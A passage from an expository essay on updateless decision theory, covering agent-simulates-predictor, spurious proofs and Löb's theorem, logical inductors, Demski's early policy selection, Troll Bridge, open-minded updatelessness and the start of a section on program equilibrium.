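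Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler game that exposes the same flaw. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A human who has heard that the other player is a superb predictor writes 9. The updateless agent foresees this, and its best reply is to write 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

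### The version with proofs

Vladimir Slepnev made Drescher's problem precise in 2011 with an agent that searches for proofs. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, such an agent has its own source code, a program describing its environment, a list of policies and a list of outcomes ordered from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it takes each policy in turn and looks for a proof that following the policy would lead to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof, and if it finds none, it moves on to the next outcome.

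In the blackmail case with the virus, the agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. It can prove that a policy of refusing loses nothing, so it refuses. It cannot prove the same of a policy of paying, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. The proof has to identify every copy and model of the agent in the environment, so nobody needs to draw a graph of logical effects.

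Slepnev's agent checks every proof up to some length M and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor checks only much shorter proofs, but it uses a stronger logic. It has an extra axiom stating that the agent's logic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The predictor can therefore reason as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box contains some amount X.
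2. It will then prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + $1,000.
3. It will take one box only if it also finds a proof that one box yields more than X + $1,000.
4. If it did take one box, its logic would have proved two different payoffs for an action it really takes, which is a contradiction.
5. The agent's logic is consistent, so the agent will take both boxes.

This argument works for any X, so it is short enough for the predictor to find.

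The result changes if the agent has the stronger logic. Suppose the predictor can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The agent searches proofs up to a fixed length in set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent can then prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box. It proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds no proof that another action yields more, and takes one box.

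If the agent and the predictor swap logics and search limits, the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. It ends up $999,000 poorer than the agent before the swap. One could argue that its choice is still right, since it cannot prove that the predictor is reliable.

An agent that searched only for short proofs could do well in Slepnev's problem, because the predictor could check its whole search. But the agent would have to stop searching early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, and late enough to have established that the forecasts are accurate. An agent that relies on proofs probably never reaches a point where both conditions hold.

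### The $5 and $10 problem

Proof-searching agents can also fail without a predictor, because of the impossible suppositions that Schwarz and Barnett criticised in functional decision theory. To compare its options, a deterministic program must work out what would happen if it did something that it will not do. If the agent knows that it will not take an action, the action has probability zero, and calculating the expected utility given that action requires dividing zero by zero. Because a false statement implies every statement, "if I take this action, I get nothing" is true of any action the agent does not take.

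Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and the program for its environment, which pays whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

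With enough time to search, this agent takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The misleading proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent's logic can prove this.
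4. Löb's theorem says that if a logic can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the agent acts on it, so more thinking will not correct the mistake.

This agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first would quickly discover what each bill is worth, but Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that this safeguard is fragile. If the environment performs a long calculation before paying the $10, a proof of what the $10 is worth has to follow that calculation and becomes longer. The misleading proof doesn't need to include the calculation, because it concerns an agent that never takes the $10. Slepnev also constructs an agent that accepts proofs from a separate program after checking that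 they are valid. That program can still make the agent choose the worse option by giving it a valid but misleading proof.

The algorithm that starts with the best outcome has some protection when it evaluates its own choice. If it proved that it would not follow a policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, since a false statement implies anything. It would then adopt a policy that it had proved it would not adopt, so no such proof exists if its logic is consistent. Some agents get the same effect from an explicit rule, called the chicken rule, under which they take any action as soon as they prove that they will not take it.

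However, this protection fails when the algorithm evaluates another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". The algorithm can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", so it can also prove that outputting "Medium" would pay 3, and it may therefore recommend "Medium". It is unclear what the right answer would mean, because this program makes no choice.

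An agent's uncertainty about its own action makes the division possible but does not guarantee sensible results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because it would go right only if it were broken. If that is its whole reason for going left, its reasoning is circular.

An agent can instead explore, by occasionally taking each action at times it cannot predict and learning from the results. Even this can mislead it, because the results of single actions do not show what would follow from a policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies to be a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. The agent might steal as a rare experiment and go unpunished, because the interviewer cannot foresee the theft or treats it as a one-off, but it would never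 get the job if its policy were to steal.

### Logical uncertainty and logical inductors

A proof-searching agent knows nothing about what a program will do unless it has a proof. A more natural agent would have degrees of belief about what programs will do, including its own and the predictor's. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for such logical uncertainty.

*Logical Induction* compares a coin toss with the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. Thinking about a fair coin cannot move the probability of heads from 50%. A reasonable person might first give the claim about π a probability of 10%, and enough calculation would move this close to 0% or 100% without any new observation. But probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is an 8, this follows from the definition of π alone, so an ideal reasoner must be certain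 of it from the start.

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. It works like a stock market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price is the inductor's probability for the statement. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast, and a separate process keeps proving theorems. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If the prices had a pattern of errors that some trader could detect, that trader would keep making money from it, so the inductor must eventually correct the pattern.

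An inductor that meets this condition learns to assign about 10% probability to "this digit is a 7" for digits that are too hard to compute, long before anyone proves what they are. Its beliefs also become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its own future beliefs. It learns to trust stronger proof systems too, so the difference between the predictor's logic and the agent's matters much less than how long each has run its inductor.

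Most of these guarantees concern the long run. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the known algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and may take a very long time to reach good beliefs. It is also unclear whether the algorithm has sensible beliefs about impossible suppositions, which an agent makes whenever it considers an action it will not take. Switching to a logical inductor does not solve agent simulates predictor, because an agent that runs its inductor for long enough will become nearly certain of the forecast and take both boxes.

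### Choosing the policy early

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the agent choose its policy before its inductor has learned too much. Let Pₙ be the inductor's beliefs after n stages, and suppose the agent faces a decision problem, numbered n, for which it can afford to compute Pₙ. Let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. A policy is a program that receives the beliefs Pₙ and returns an action, so the later beliefs play the part that observations play in Dai's theory. The agent proceeds as follows:

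1. Run the inductor to stage m = f(n).
2. Using only the beliefs Pₘ, estimate the expected utility of each policy on a finite list, given that the agent adopts it.
3. Adopt the policy with the highest estimate. On rare rounds that Pₘ cannot predict, adopt a random policy from the list instead.
4. Run the inductor to stage n, give Pₙ to the policy and take the action it returns.

In symbols, when the agent is not exploring, it adopts

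best = argmaxₚ Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m, policy(x) = p],

and its action is best(Pₙ). Here Eₘ is the expectation according to Pₘ. The formula refers to an unspecified problem x because the early market may not yet trade in statements long enough to mention n. The policy can look at the actual problem later.

The list of policies grows with n so it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. If the agent picks the policy with the highest estimate from a long list of poorly understood policies, it will probably pick one whose value the inductor has overestimated. If the list grows slowly, a trader has time to find the policies with the highest estimates and profit by betting against them, which brings the estimates down.

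In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, suppose the predictor can run its inductor to stage g(n), which comes after f(n) but before n. The predictor fills the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. At stage f(n), the agent does not yet know the forecast, but it has reason to expect that the forecast will match its policy, because the predictor has enough time to repeat the calculation that selects the policy.

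| Policy | Opaque box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action that the later beliefs rate highest | Empty | $1,000 |
| Always take one box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box slightly more than 95% of the time | Full | Almost $1,000,050 |

The agent therefore adopts a policy of always or nearly always taking one box. It later calculates that the box is full, but this does not change the policy. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence in one-boxing, the best policy is to take one box every time. The random rounds also help because they are unpredictable at stage f(n) but not at stage g(n), so when the agent tries one-boxing, the predictor can predict this and fill the box. The agent then learns what the policy earns when others foresee it, which the would-be security guard could not learn from an unpredictable theft.

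The method also handles the $5 and $10 problem. Because the agent sometimes adopts a random policy, it takes the $10 on some rounds. A trader that kept betting on a bad result from taking the $10 would then lose money, so an untested false belief cannot keep the agent from taking the $10 indefinitely. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) bases a general theory of choice on a similar idea. Its agents test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards.

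Demski also applies the method to a form of blackmail that exploits EDT agents. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a corporate scandal. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. But a policy of paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for refusing, so an agent that chooses its policy before it knows about the letter will refuse to pay.

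Demski's method estimates the value of a policy as EDT would, by treating its adoption as evidence, but does so from an early stage of the agent's thinking. An agent's designer can ask what would happen with a different agent in its place. The agent cannot do this once it knows what it will do, but at an early stage it does not yet know. On Demski's view, the question "what would happen if I did otherwise" therefore has a series of answers from different stages of thinking. No single one is correct, but some are more useful for making decisions.

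### How early is early enough

The method doesn't specify how to choose f. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and pays if the digit is even and asks for money if it is odd. If the digit is still too hard to compute at stage f(n), the agent pays when asked. With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but it chooses its policies with cruder beliefs. If n is a million and f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent chooses its policy at about stage 20.

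Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it works only with a well-chosen f. *Predictable Exploration*, a companion post, proposes making each decision at the earliest stage where the agent can make it sensibly, but does not define "sensibly". The theory of logical inductors offers little help because, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, it gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task requires. In some cases no choice of f is early enough. Planting flowers may be the best policy for an agent whose creator would have built it only if it was going to plant them. But if the agent's starting axioms already imply that it exists, there is no stage at which its existence is an open question.

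Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment that the proposal resembles Dai's UDT 2. Demski replied that the new method has a precise definition, which UDT 2 lacks, and that f determines how updateless the agent is. The agent also cannot reconsider its policy after stage f(n), unless the policy allows it.

### Is it a fair test?

Chris Leong argues in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* that this problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the outcome depends on how the agent reasons. The predictor can foresee a choice only if the agent's reasoning is simple enough, so two agents that both take one box could receive different amounts. Another participant in the discussion had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems and found that agent simulates predictor fits none of them. All three classes use idealised settings, such as programs that can find out whether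 any computation halts, and the participant had not managed to define a class of fair problems for ordinary programs.

Dai, replying to Leong, was more interested in whether a problem captures something about the real world. Dai thinks this one does, because it simplifies a bargaining problem. Leong suspected that any theory that does well on such problems must do worse on others. Dai answered that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. This seems right as long as the predictor can foresee the result of that first step. If identifying the problem takes more computation than the predictor has, the original difficulty remains.

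Another reply is that the problem is fair when it is repeated. Suppose the agent and predictor meet many times, and the predictor is a logical inductor that can look back at every earlier round. If the agent consistently follows a policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, however complicated the agent's program is, and from then on only the policy matters. This defence depends on a long record, so it does not make Drescher's single encounter fair. Leong's complaint also applies to much of ordinary life, where people predict one another from a rough idea of how they think and may distrust someone whose reasoning they cannot follow.

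### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a problem based on an argument by Sam Eisenstat, seems to defeat early-stage policy selection whatever f is. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 5, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth 0.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents Eisenstat's original case without the troll. The agent crosses only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that crossing yields 10. The bad reason is that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If the agent crosses, it must have found its proof, so Peano arithmetic can also prove that the agent crosses and gets 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only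 if it is inconsistent, in which case the bridge blows up. The agent can follow this argument, so it proves that crossing yields 0 and does not cross.

Staying is a reasonable choice for an agent that insists on proof, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But it is odd that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up. Eisenstat objects that the argument goes against the direction of causation, from the action back to the proof search that produced it. A chess player would make a similar mistake if he saw a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves but rejected it because only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate.

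For an agent that uses early-stage policy selection, the bad reason is exploration. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses on one of its random rounds. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses on this round, it gets 0". Demski sketches the argument for rounds late enough that the early beliefs reliably respect what the inductor has proved:

1. Suppose the inductor has proved C by stage f(n). Its early beliefs then value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the policy it rates highest does not cross.
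2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
3. A proof of C would therefore make C true. By Löb's theorem, C has a proof.

Once f(n) is large enough for the inductor to find this proof, the agent refuses to cross except when exploring, and on those rounds the bridge does blow up. It may have crossed safely many times before. A slower-growing f only postpones the refusal, because f must keep growing for the agent's policies to keep improving.

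A learning agent that does no logical reasoning can also fail here, but only if it starts out expecting crossing to go badly. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. An agent that can follow the argument from Löb's theorem would eventually stop crossing even if it started out optimistic. It would refuse even if the explosion left it only slightly worse off than staying, because it is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed.

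Christiano doubted that the proof works and suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90% of the market's money trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as the inductor proves a statement, this trader will lose its money once the proof appears. Demski had not checked the argument in detail and conceded that it might fail for inductors that approach certainty more gradually.

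If the argument holds, it has no easy fix. One possible fix is to change the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradictions Löb's theorem creates in standard ones, and an agent using such a logic might be unable to complete the troll argument. Another is to remove the exploration that the troll punishes, but exploration keeps the agent from settling on the $5. The chicken rule, which serves the same purpose for agents that rely on proofs, is vulnerable to a similar troll.

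## From which beliefs the policy should be chosen

Early-stage policy selection works only if the agent chooses its policy at the right stage of its thinking, and the method does not specify which stage that is. Every agent that chooses policies has this problem, because the quality of a policy depends on the beliefs used to choose it.

Later beliefs have an obvious advantage. Let x be something the agent can find out, and let u(x, y) be the utility of action y if x is true. An agent that acts before finding out can expect at most max_y E[u(x, y)]. One that waits can expect E[max_y u(x, y)], which is never smaller. For the oil company, these figures were 25 and 35. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power, points out that choosing a policy g in advance can bring the same benefit, since

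E[max_y u(x, y)] = max_g E[u(x, g(x))].

This equality can fail when a predictor makes the probability of x depend on g, and choosing in advance can then be worth more than waiting. But the agent has to know how x depends on g, and learning this may take long experience or calculation. An agent that chooses from earlier beliefs has more ways to influence predictors but knows less about which are worth using.

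### A coin made of mathematics

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces Omega's coin with a digit of π. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on finding it even. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each parity a probability of one half. A policy of paying is therefore worth $4,950, as it was with the coin, even though the digit, unlike the coin toss, could not have turned out differently.

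This makes Omega's forecast hard to define. The 10,001st digit is 5, so a game that uses this digit requires Omega to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Suppose the agent's program computes the digit and hands over $100 only if it is odd. If Omega runs the program unchanged, the program computes an odd digit and hands over the $100, so Omega pays out $10,000. Yet the program would refuse to pay if the digit really were even. Nesov's Omega avoids this mistake by replacing the step that computes the parity with the answer "even" before it runs the program. The altered program refuses, so Omega pays nothing.

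In a comment, Wei Dai asked what happens if the "coin" is the parity of zero. Omega can replace the one subroutine that computes a distant digit, but a program may rely on zero being even in many places. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, because it depends on how Omega's own program makes the change. There is an answer if Omega only has to predict what the agent would do when told that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent's program with that message as input.

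*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a similar problem. One method in the notes scores each mathematical theory by the chance that it satisfies a randomly chosen test of consistency, which also gives each statement a score. The method has difficulty with statements about what the agent would do if a digit of π were different.

Dai also suggested how the agent could pay without imagining false mathematics. When the agent's subroutine returns "even", the digit may be even, or the agent may be the altered copy inside Omega's forecast. The agent cannot tell which, so it should act as if it did not know the digit.

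### When the digit is easy to compute

Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying even when the answer is obvious. An AI has to write a successor program that will face Nesov's problem. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the successor can, and all the winnings go to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether the successor will pay when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, it accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays even when the digit's parity is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

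To act as such a successor would, an agent must keep giving weight to a world where the digit is odd, even after calculating that such a world is impossible. Slepnev found this startling but could not see how to avoid it.

The argument does not show that an agent should pay for every digit. As a commenter pointed out, the AI will not take the bet if the digit is so simple that the AI already knows it when writing the successor. Whether to pay depends on the beliefs used to choose the policy, not on what the agent can compute now. Paying is the better policy if those beliefs give a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1%, to the digit being odd. An agent should therefore pay if it could not compute the digit when it chose its policy, and refuse if it already knew the answer, but this does not settle when it should choose its policy.

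Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes a case with higher stakes. An agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe, which it can use to make either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. It has control because of the parity of the millionth digit of π. With the opposite parity, an agent that wants only staples would have had control and could have made either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. Before learning the digit, both agents would have gladly agreed that whichever gained control would make what the other wanted. It is much less clear that the paperclip agent should make staples once it knows the digit. Dai notes that people with different values who build an AI together face a similar choice. They can agree now on how much weight to give each person's values, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more of the relevant mathematics.

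### Ignoring observations but not calculations

One possible answer is to choose the policy from beliefs that ignore how coins land but include whatever the agent calculates. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave a theoretical reason for this distinction. An updateless agent learns from an observation only where it is in a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas it can learn from a calculation what those worlds are like, or that one of them does not belong in the collection. However, another commenter imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing the fact feels exactly like not knowing the answer.

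*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* shows that designers can also confuse two kinds of logical updatelessness. The paper's agent does not update on which logical theory is true, but this does not make it updateless about the results of computations.

A commenter gave a practical reason too, in a discussion with the researcher Martín Soto. An agent that always uses its calculations never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb problem common in real life. It loses money when Omega bets on digits of π, but such bets are rare. Soto answered that philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that a sharp line separates facts of logic from facts about the world. Other agents might also gain an advantage by committing before they calculate.

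The commenter did not see why the line had to be sharp, since a designer can specify which inputs count as observations. The more serious difficulty seems to be that an agent using every calculation fails in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, and it may lose money in the same way to any weaker predictor that understands how it reasons.

### Serving worlds that do not exist

Ignoring observations can also go badly wrong if the prior is poor. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent whose prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards love agents that update, and will reward the agent if its policy on Earth is what an updating agent would do. When Omega asks for $100 on Earth, an updateless agent refuses if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

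A lower prior probability does not remove the problem. If Lizard World has a probability of one in a million, a reward worth about $5 billion is enough to make the agent refuse, and no evidence the agent collects will reduce the lizards' influence. An agent that has to learn what its world is like needs a broad prior. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some probability to every world a computer program could produce, including many strange ones.

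Dai doubted that this problem is special to updateless agents. An agent that updates might also believe that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. A reasonable prior would give little weight to such gods, and could presumably give little weight to Lizard World too. Demski replied that there are more ways to correct an agent that updates. Evidence can count against a hypothesis about a god, and a trainer can give the agent feedback on how much its actions are really worth. Neither would correct an updateless agent, because only the prior probability of Lizard World matters to it.

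Another commenter suggested that worlds that punish an action might balance those that reward it. Demski admitted overstating the case, but still thought the rewards and punishments were unlikely to cancel out completely. Unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, such an agent will probably often care more about imaginary worlds than about what it knows about its own world.

In Demski's other example, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. An updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks it has given up $10,000 because of a heads result that never happened, and Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then. Dai thought paying was fine, and another commenter compared the example to a single mugging with a recurring fee. Demski later agreed that it persuades only people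 who already share the intuition. It adds no new argument against paying, since each week's payment has the same expected value under the prior as the first.

### Open-minded updateless decision theory

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that agents revise their priors when they become aware of new possibilities, and then reconsider their policies. The proposal was originally motivated by agents that commit to a policy before thinking of everything relevant. Suppose an agent adopts a policy of paying Omega without having thought of No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for refusing. When it thinks of No-mega, it can add that possibility to its prior and choose again. Reflecting on how to set priors can also justify a revision, but merely seeing the coin land tails does not.

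Adding hypotheses partway through learning can cause problems even for ordinary learners. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a learner using an earlier method for adding them loses the usual guarantee that its beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis. They propose another method that preserves a version of the guarantee.

Demski goes further and considers letting ordinary evidence change the prior after a delay. Let Pₙ be the beliefs the agent would have if it had updated its original prior on everything it learned up to time n. Under a condition called Eventual Learning, the agent at time t chooses its policy using P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but may grow slowly.

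For example, let f(t) be the base-2 logarithm of t, with time measured in weeks, and suppose Omega first reports its coin toss in week 10. The agent pays each week until week 1,024, when it starts to use its beliefs from week 10 and stops paying. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent can keep paying, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest result. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn, but does not insist on it as a rule of rationality.

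A second condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's choices are best according to Pₙ. Since this includes P₀, the agent's choices must eventually be best according to its original prior as well as its updated beliefs. Nobody knows whether a prior can meet this condition and still be broad enough for the agent to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging.

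Eventual Learning gives up dynamic consistency, because at the start the agent would want to bind itself to keep paying for the old coin toss. Demski answers that an agent should stick to its prior only if it has reason to trust that prior. For example, if an AI's designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to discover which is correct, they would want it to abandon the wrong one.

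Slepnev objected that an ordinary updateless agent can do this already, because finding out and then acting on the answer is itself a policy, and often the best one. Demski replied with an AI that gives equal probability to two hypotheses about what is valuable, puppies or rainbows, and can find out which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Slepnev is right if each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. But some hypotheses are "nosy neighbors", on which rainbows, say, are just as valuable in the world where the puppy hypothesis is true. The expected values are then as follows:

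| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbors, the AI makes rainbows whatever it discovers. Slepnev found it hard to see how such a hypothesis could make sense. Demski gave the example of a utility function that depends on the results of mathematical computations, some of which are good models of other worlds. The broader worry applies even if the hypotheses make no sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

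Demski also explores a compromise in which different hypotheses bargain over the policy. Suppose an agent has $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, using the same coin toss. A standard bargaining rule, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If both sides would otherwise have nothing, the agent should pay twice. This leaves it with $300 after tails and $20,500 after heads, for a product of 6,150,000, compared with 6,100,000 for paying three times and zero for paying every time. But if each side would otherwise keep its $500, the tails side can only lose from a deal, so it has no reason to make one. Demski therefore imagines that the payments are part of a larger bargain. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists a later post by Demski on the subject, *Geometric UDT* (November 2025).

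In a December 2025 comment on Demski's 2024 post, Vanessa Kosoy agreed that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly updateless. An agent that learns eventually relies on something like updated beliefs, so it cannot care forever about a world that did not happen. Kosoy proposes that agents rely on their priors about physics but learn about logic, and expects a theory along these lines, called Formal Computational Realism, to imply something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved this.

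An agent can follow Kosoy's approach to physics and still take observations into account. Diffractor describes Kosoy's rule for updating, under which an agent that observes h also keeps track of two numbers. One is the probability λ that it would reach h, and the other is the expected utility b that comes from not reaching h. Roughly, the agent maximises

λ × (expected utility from here on) + b,

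so it still considers how its policy affects other branches. Kosoy's agents plan for the worst case among a set of possible environments. The worst case can depend on the policy, which is how the rule can account for some predictors.

In 2024, Demski also noted that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to remain one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. One difficulty is that a decision now and a later decision may be evidence about different things. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that a person's choice of how to program an AI is probably most closely correlated with other people's choices, while a choice the AI makes a thousand years later may be correlated mainly with other AIs' choices. The person might not want the AI to act on correlations that the person's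 own choice lacks. Demski expects any proof to need an assumption that rules out such cases.

### Planned and unplanned observations

Diffractor starts from the fact that an agent cannot plan for everything. A policy can specify a response to each thing the agent might see, but the agent has to do calculations to choose the policy, such as estimating how much it gains from being known to keep secrets. The results of these calculations affect what the agent does, just as observations would. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if it cannot or did not.

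The agent cannot solve this by making the policy also cover the results of its calculations. Choosing among these larger policies would require further calculations, whose results the policies would not cover. Even without this addition, the policies are large. Ten yes-or-no observations can occur in 1,024 sequences, which gives about a million ways behaviour in one situation might affect another.

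Because the agent is still learning how its actions affect other situations, its earlier and later selves may disagree about this. Diffractor's algorithm uses the beliefs of different selves for different effects of the same action:

| Effect of the action | Example | Whose beliefs count |
|---|---|---|
| On the future | Paying Omega costs $100 | The present self's |
| On how likely the agent was to get here | Being willing to take one box makes a full transparent box more likely | Those of the past self that the action affects |
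| On other branches | Paying after tails earns $10,000 after heads | Those of the latest self that did not know which branch it would be on |

When weighing effects on other branches, the agent uses the beliefs of its best-informed past self that could still have made a useful commitment. Earlier selves would have preferred to wait for more information, and later ones already know which branch they are on. In Nesov's problem, the agent therefore uses its beliefs from just before it learned the digit's parity. This also suggests that, in Dai's question about zero, an agent that has always known that zero is even keeps its money, because it has no past self that didn't know.

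The algorithm also includes a correction for cases where an earlier self expects a later one to make mistakes. Deciding later is usually better, but not if an opponent can see a commitment made now and can't predict what the agent will do later. If keeping an earlier self's promise turns out to be far worse than that self imagined, the effects on the future can outweigh the promise.

Diffractor reports that, under strong assumptions, mixing a little of this algorithm into any way of responding to observations does at least as well as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. But Diffractor could not simply use a logical inductor for the beliefs. By December 2025, Diffractor had published five of ten planned posts, and the full algorithm was due in the eighth.

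### The value of information and the value of commitment

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no rule about which facts to ignore can work for every prior. Knowing the trillionth digit of π might help an agent in many situations, including some it cannot foresee. But if the agent lets its actions depend on the digit, it may lose the benefits of coordinating with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. The same trade-off arises for every other fact.

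Soto argues against having the agent learn everything first and then decide what to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the benefit of commitment, and otherwise the agent is simply updateless.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it can learn whatever it likes as long as it responds as its past self would have wanted. It could look up the trillionth digit, use it in other calculations and still pay Omega. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the agent still has to decide from its prior which actions should depend on which facts, and it may decide badly. Yudkowsky's answer seems right for any problem the prior describes well, but Soto's worry is about problems the prior leaves out or gets wrong. A real agent will meet many of these, especially when it deals with other agents as complicated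 as itself.

Another commenter argued that information should never hurt an agent, because the agent can always do what it would have done without the information. Soto thinks only a completely updateless agent would be safe from harmful information in every case, and such an agent can never correct a bad prior. In practice, an agent might find that learning about certain subjects is usually safe.

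Soto also doubts that open-mindedness removes the trade-off, since other agents might exploit an agent's willingness to revise its prior. A defender of the proposal replied that if the agent has specific reasons to expect this, it can take them into account and stop revising, and that if it has none, it is arbitrary to assume that revising would be harmful. Demski argued that an agent facing the same problem repeatedly can get some of both benefits by sometimes paying Omega and sometimes refusing. Soto accepted that this is possible but said that the agent still has to give up one of the benefits each time.

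It is unclear whether a fully updateless agent or one that always updates would do better in the long run. Soto compares a fully updateless agent to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and risks everything on a favourable bet. Such a gambler wins a fortune in a few possible futures but is ruined in most of them, while more cautious gamblers tend to last longer. An agent that always updates avoids staking everything on its prior, but other agents can exploit it and may take most of what it has.

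## Programs that read each other's source code

An agent's prior is least reliable when it concerns other agents as complicated as itself. Program games remove much of the resulting uncertainty by letting each agent read the code the other uses to decide.

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code and outputs an action. The players then get the payoffs for those actions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different one.

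Submitting a program amounts to choosing a policy, because the program takes the other player's source code as its observation and assigns an action to every source code it might receive. The other program is also a policy, so each player chooses how to respond to the other player's policy, not just to the other player's action.

### CliqueBot and the folk theorem

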